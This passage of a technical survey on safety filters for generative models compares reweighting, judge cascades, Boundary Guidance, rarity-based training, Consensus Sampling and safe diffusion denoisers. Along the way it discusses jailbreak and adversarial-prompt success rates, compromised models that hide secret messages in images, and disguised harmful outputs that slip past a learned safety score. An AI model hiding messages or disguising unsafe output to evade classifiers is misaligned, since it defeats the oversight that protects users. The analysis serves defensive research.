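With $\tau = 3$, A, B and R all have a cost of 0 and U has a cost of 1. Raising the filter strength to $\lambda = 4$ gives U the same weight as before, $e^{-4}$. The unsafe share is 0.18%, about what it was with the original cost at $\lambda = 1$, but R now keeps 99.8% of its ideal probability instead of 14%.

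This rule keeps some of the probability of an acceptable answer that lands just above the threshold. If R had a cost of 3.2, a hard filter at 3 would delete it, but this rule would keep 45% of its ideal probability with the same unsafe share. Unsafe answers below the threshold pass at full weight, as they do with a hard filter. Above the threshold, scoring errors matter four times as much as they did at $\lambda = 1$.

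### A slower judge for uncertain cases

If the cost model can't classify an output confidently, a better judge can decide. Cunningham and colleagues built such a cascade in 2026. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes it as a system in which a second classifier examines only the conversations that the first does not classify confidently.

Suppose the filter passes answers that the cost model scores below 1, blocks those it scores above 3, and sends the rest to a judge that recognizes 90% of the acceptable accounts. R then keeps about 90% of its ideal probability, and only one answer in 100 goes to the judge. Even if the judge needs 100 times as much computation per answer as the cost model, the filter's total computation only doubles. Users whose answers go to the judge wait longer.

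A cascade corrects only the errors that reach the judge. If the cost model confidently gave R a cost of 4, the system would block it without sending it to the judge. Sending the judge a small random share of the blocked answers would at least reveal such errors. The judge's labels also need to come from different people than the cost model's, or the judge would probably repeat many of the cost model's errors.

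### Training the generator to avoid the boundary

Developers often train a generator to avoid being blocked by a separate safety classifier. Ball and Haupt argue that this encourages the generator to produce answers just on the safe side of the cutoff, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. The classifier passes some unsafe answers there, and small changes in wording can make it block harmless ones.

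Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers that the classifier can judge confidently. If $t(y)$ is the classifier's probability that an answer is unsafe and the cutoff is 0.5, the reward is

$$u(y) + |t(y) - 0.5|,$$

where $u(y)$ is a helpfulness score from another model. The second term rewards clearly unsafe answers as much as clearly safe ones, because the classifier will catch them. The argument assumes that showing an answer becomes less valuable as its score rises, while blocking it becomes more valuable. If the cutoff is where the two values are equal, the system does worst exactly at the cutoff.

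Ball and Haupt trained four chat models on 7,880 prompts, of which 4,000 were jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers), 3,000 were ordinary instructions and 880 were harmful questions. They used Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. GPT-4.1 then rated the complete system's answers, counting a blocked answer as harmless but unhelpful.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
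|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, but helpfulness hardly changed for the three larger ones. The February 2026 preprint said the method improved both safety and utility. The conference abstract of *Don't Walk the Line* says more cautiously that the method improves safety "while maintaining or improving" utility.

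The experiments compare models trained with Boundary Guidance to the same models before that training. They show that Boundary Guidance helps, but not that it beats ordinary training against the filter, the practice Ball and Haupt criticize. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The method depends on a capable generator and a good classifier. Without the helpfulness score in the reward, the smallest model refused nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Replacing Llama Guard 2 with the smaller ShieldGemma-2B lowered the helpfulness of Qwen2.5-7B from 2.99 to 2.10. Another variant rewarded answers to unsafe prompts for being more blatantly unsafe, on the theory that the classifier would catch them. This variant made three of the four systems more harmful and all four less helpful.

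The method could do more harm than good for rare acceptable answers. Suppose the classifier scores are 0.02 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.40 for R and 0.90 for U. A cutoff of 0.5 alone passes A, B and R and blocks U. If training then reaches the KL-penalized optimum for the margin $|t - 0.5|$ with a strength of 10, the share of blocked answers falls from 9% to about 5%. But R falls to about 2% of its ideal probability, a larger proportional drop than U's, because its score is the closest to the cutoff.

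The main results measure helpfulness and harmfulness but not diversity, so they cannot show whether this happens in practice. Training might instead move the accounts toward wordings that the classifier rates as clearly safe. That would help a user who needs the facts, but not a nurse who needs the blunt wording. Ball and Haupt also warn that the method may produce more of any type of harmful output that the classifier wrongly labels safe with high confidence.

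### Rewarding outcomes in inverse proportion to their frequency

Ordinary reinforcement learning can lose acceptable answers even when the score treats them all alike. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces this to how updates depend on frequency. In its simplified model without a KL penalty, the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change during training according to

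$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the amount by which the reward of outcome $i$ exceeds the current average. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger push and pulls further ahead.

If all outcomes have the same reward, both $a_i$ and $a_j$ are zero and the odds don't change, so the paper's claim that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable is too strong. But the formula does explain how a rare good answer can become less likely relative to a common one while training is still removing bad answers.

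The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The push then no longer depends on frequency, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

In practice, the method estimates the probabilities from a small group of samples and limits how large the correction can be.

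The experiments measure coverage directly, but of correct answers rather than safe ones. On three reasoning tasks where all valid answers are known, the model trained with the method could find 44%, 90% and 61% of them, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. In one molecule-design task, the method found 1,580 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 418 for GRPO on the same budget. The gain depends on settings that are hard to choose in advance. On the first reasoning task, with the same limit on the correction, coverage was 44% with groups of 16 samples, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

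A safety filter has a different target. If A, B and R had equal rewards and U had none, each acceptable answer would get a third of the probability, making R 30 times as common as under the ideal filter $p^*$. This may suit someone who wants a list of options, but most people who ask about cleaning products need the usual warning.

### How a rarity bonus can raise an unsafe answer

An unsafe answer that the cost fails to penalize is a more serious problem. Suppose the harmful instructions include a disguised version, V, with a base probability of 0.1% and a learned cost of 0. The other harmful instructions keep a probability of 8.9% and a cost of 4.

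The table compares ordinary reweighting at $\lambda = 1$ with two ways of favoring rare answers. The moderate bonus multiplies each answer's weight by $1/\sqrt{p(y)}$. The last column shows the end point of inverse probability scaling with a reward of $4 - c(y)$ and no KL penalty.

| Answer | Ideal filter | No bonus | Moderate bonus | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual warning | 87.9% | 92.5% | 78.7% | 29.6% |
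| B: fuller warning | 11.0% | 7.0% | 16.9% | 25.9% |
| R: toxicologist's account | 1.1% | 0.16% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| U: harmful instructions | 0 | 0.19% | 0.48% | 0 |
| V: disguised instructions | 0 | 0.12% | 2.8% | 29.6% |

The moderate bonus restores R to almost exactly its ideal probability. It also makes V 24 times as likely and raises the total share of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 3.3%. V gains more than R because V is rarer. With inverse probability scaling, V becomes as common as the usual warning.

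A KL penalty would pull the result back toward the base model's proportions, and small groups of samples might rarely include V during training. Both would make the increase smaller, but they would also reduce the benefit to R. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* acknowledges that more diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward doesn't penalize them enough.

A developer should therefore look for unsafe answers with low costs before adding a bonus for rarity. α-DPG and training combined with rejection are less prone to this problem because they target the base model's proportions among the answers that pass. They would preserve V but not raise it far above its original frequency.

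### Diversity only on request

Mode-conditioned training keeps varied answers separate from ordinary ones. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes one such method, MoDA, in which a single model answers each training prompt six times, with a short instruction that assigns it a numbered role, such as "You are role 3." Each answer earns a diversity reward based on how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. Without the role instruction, the model gives one answer as usual.

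A quality gate limits the reward for being different. The developers score five of the original model's answers to each prompt, and a new answer earns this reward only if its score exceeds a threshold based on those five scores. When they removed both the gate and the quality reward, the model produced the most varied answers of any version, but its performance on general tests collapsed when it used the roles.

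With the full method, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18 before training. The average distance between its answers to open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Its accuracy on seven general tests, without the roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The gains were much smaller on one of the four diversity tasks, which asked for ideas for scientific papers.

Quality sometimes fell as variety increased. When the model reasoned before answering, the average distance on one creative-writing test tripled, but the quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. For example, when asked for a book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, but some, such as *The Night Fire*, seem to fit the request less well.

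With this design, people who want unusual answers could ask for a set of alternatives, while everyone else would still get the usual warning first. But nothing ensures that any of the six roles will produce a toxicologist's account. The published gate also uses a general quality score. If the gate used the learned cost instead, R would not receive the diversity reward if it scored above the threshold, and V would receive it.

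Reweighting can also increase variety without any training. Wu and Farnia generate several candidates for each prompt and reweight them to increase the entropy of the whole collection while staying close to the original weights. With 10 candidates per prompt and 20,000 samples, the effective number of different continuations for OLMo rose from 366 to 377, or about 3%. A measure that gives more influence to common outputs rose by 18%. In three summarization tests, the new weights increased variety without a statistically significant loss of quality compared with one of the standard methods.

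The method can only redistribute probability among the candidates in its pool, and a pool of ten rarely contains R. Like other diversity scores, the entropy doesn't show which classes gained weight, so a safety filter would have to remove unsafe candidates first.

### Requiring several models to agree

All the remedies so far depend on a score to recognize unsafe outputs. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) study harms that no inspection of the output can reliably detect, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Their method compares the probabilities that several generative models give to the same output. An output that only a compromised model is likely to produce is suspicious even if it looks harmless.

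Suppose there are $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, though nobody knows which ones. Consensus Sampling works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and draws an output $y$ from it.
2. It calculates the probability of $y$ under every model and sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. It returns $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest divided by the average of all $k$.
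4. If it doesn't return $y$, it starts again. After $T$ unsuccessful rounds, it abstains.

In any one round, the probability of returning a particular output $y$ is

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y),$$

where $p_{(1)}(y)$ is the lowest of the $k$ probabilities, $p_{(2)}(y)$ the next lowest, and so on. This can't exceed the average probability of $y$ under any choice of $s$ models, including the safest ones. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and over $T$ rounds gives the guarantee that the system's unsafe rate is at most $T$ times the average unsafe rate of the $s$ safest models. It holds for any definition of unsafe outputs, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the definition.

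The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains. If $W$ is the sum of $g(y)$ over all outputs, the system abstains with probability $(1-W)^T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. When two out of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, $W$ is at least 0.1. The system might then abstain up to 35% of the time with 10 rounds and up to 0.5% with 50, but the limit on the unsafe rate is five times as high with 50 rounds.

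### What happens to an answer that only one model gives

Suppose one of three models has medical training and gives a particular toxicologist's account 1% of the time, while the other two never give it. With $s = 2$, the two lowest probabilities are both zero, so $g(y) = 0$ and the system never returns the account, however many rounds it runs. If the other two models each give the account 0.01% of the time, $g(y)$ is 0.01%, and the system returns the account about as rarely as those two models do, apart from a correction for abstention.

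More generally, let $m$ models give an output with probability $x$ and let the others never give it. Among the $s$ lowest probabilities, $m - (k-s)$ are then equal to $x$, provided that this number is positive, and

$$g(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{m-(k-s)}{s}\right)x.$$

For three models and $s = 2$, this is zero when only one model gives the output, $x/2$ when two do, and $x$ when all three do. Setting $s = 3$ would keep the account that only one model gives, but the system would be answering with a randomly chosen model and would offer no protection against a bad model.

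Any system with the same guarantee must also discard the account. The guarantee covers every possible set of unsafe outputs, including the set that contains only the account. In that case, the two safest models have an unsafe rate of zero, so the system's unsafe rate can be at most $T$ times zero, which is zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a "lone 'genius' model" may also be the malicious one.

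Agreement on the content may not be enough either. If two models both explain what the gas does to the lungs but never in the same words, each model still assigns zero probability to the other's explanations. Kalai and colleagues say that even harmless language models may have very little overlap. They expect more overlap when the format restricts the answers, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

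Their image experiment avoids this difficulty. For 30 prompts, two of the three sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third always hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus Sampling never returned an unsafe picture, and it abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The formula gives $W = 1/2$ here, so the expected abstention rates are 50% and about 6%, and it was partly luck that no prompt led to an abstention with four rounds.

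Because the two ordinary sources were identical, the algorithm preserved their proportions exactly, and any rare picture they could produce kept its share. The experiment reports only unsafe outputs and abstentions, so it doesn't test what happens when safe models disagree about a rare output. The formula for $g(y)$ is better evidence for that case.

### Steering diffusion models away from unsafe examples

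At each step, a diffusion model estimates the average of all the clean images that could have led to the current noisy one. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove the unsafe images from this average.

Let $a$ be the probability that the current noisy image came from a safe image. The model's estimate $E$ is then a mixture of a safe average and an unsafe one:

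$$E = a\,E_{\text{safe}} + (1-a)\,E_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Solving for the safe average gives

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E + \frac{1-a}{a}\left(E - E_{\text{unsafe}}\right).$$

The correction points away from the unsafe average and is stronger when the image is more likely to be unsafe. If $a = 0.8$, the correction has weight 0.25. If the values were exact at every step, the process would sample from the ideal filter $p^*$, the base model restricted to safe images, and rare safe images would keep their proportions.

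Nobody can calculate $a$ exactly for a large image model, so the practical method estimates the unsafe average from a collection of unsafe images. It sets the weight to a constant times the current image's average closeness to those images. This doesn't account for how many safe images are nearby, so no single constant can be right both where safe images are plentiful and where they are scarce.

The paper uses two-dimensional data to show how the weight affects coverage. With half the correct weight, some samples were unsafe. With the correct weight, the samples covered the whole safe area and avoided the unsafe one. With twice the correct weight, they also avoided safe areas next to the unsafe data. A medical photograph that resembles a forbidden nude would be in such an area.

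In a test with adversarial prompts for nudity, 96% of attacks succeeded without protection and 63% succeeded with the safe denoiser. An existing method that changes the text guidance reduced the rate to 60%, and the two together reduced it to 47%. That is a useful improvement, but far from the exact filter in the theorem. Increasing the weight to block more attacks would risk losing more of the safe images near the boundary.

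### Keeping each sample inside a narrowing boundary

Some applications can't tolerate any unacceptable outputs. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) presents a method which guarantees that every finished sample satisfies a constraint. The guarantee requires a known function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly when sample $x$ is acceptable. For a robot, $h$ could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin.

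Random noise rarely satisfies such a constraint, so the method begins with a looser one:

$$h(x) + \epsilon(t) \geq 0.$$

The allowance $\epsilon(t)$ starts large enough to include the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the last step. At each step, the method makes the smallest change that keeps the sample within the current allowance. Most changes happen early, when the sample is still mostly noise and a small change does little damage to its details.

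The paper reports that every sample satisfied its constraints in experiments on images, physical simulations and robot movements. If a learned safety score replaced $h$, the guarantee would cover only the score. If the score wrongly classified R as unsafe, the system would never produce R.

A perfect $h$ would not ensure ideal proportions either. This method pushes samples that are heading for the unsafe region back across the boundary instead of deleting unsafe outputs. The samples may collect just inside the boundary, so acceptable outputs there could become too common instead of too rare. In the cleaning-products example, if R were the closest acceptable answer to U and all the harmful instructions became accounts, R would rise to 10%, about nine times its ideal probability.

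Gadginmath and colleagues use FID, a distance related to FID, and the Vendi Score to measure how guidance changes the distribution of images. These summary measures could easily miss the loss of a class as rare as R.
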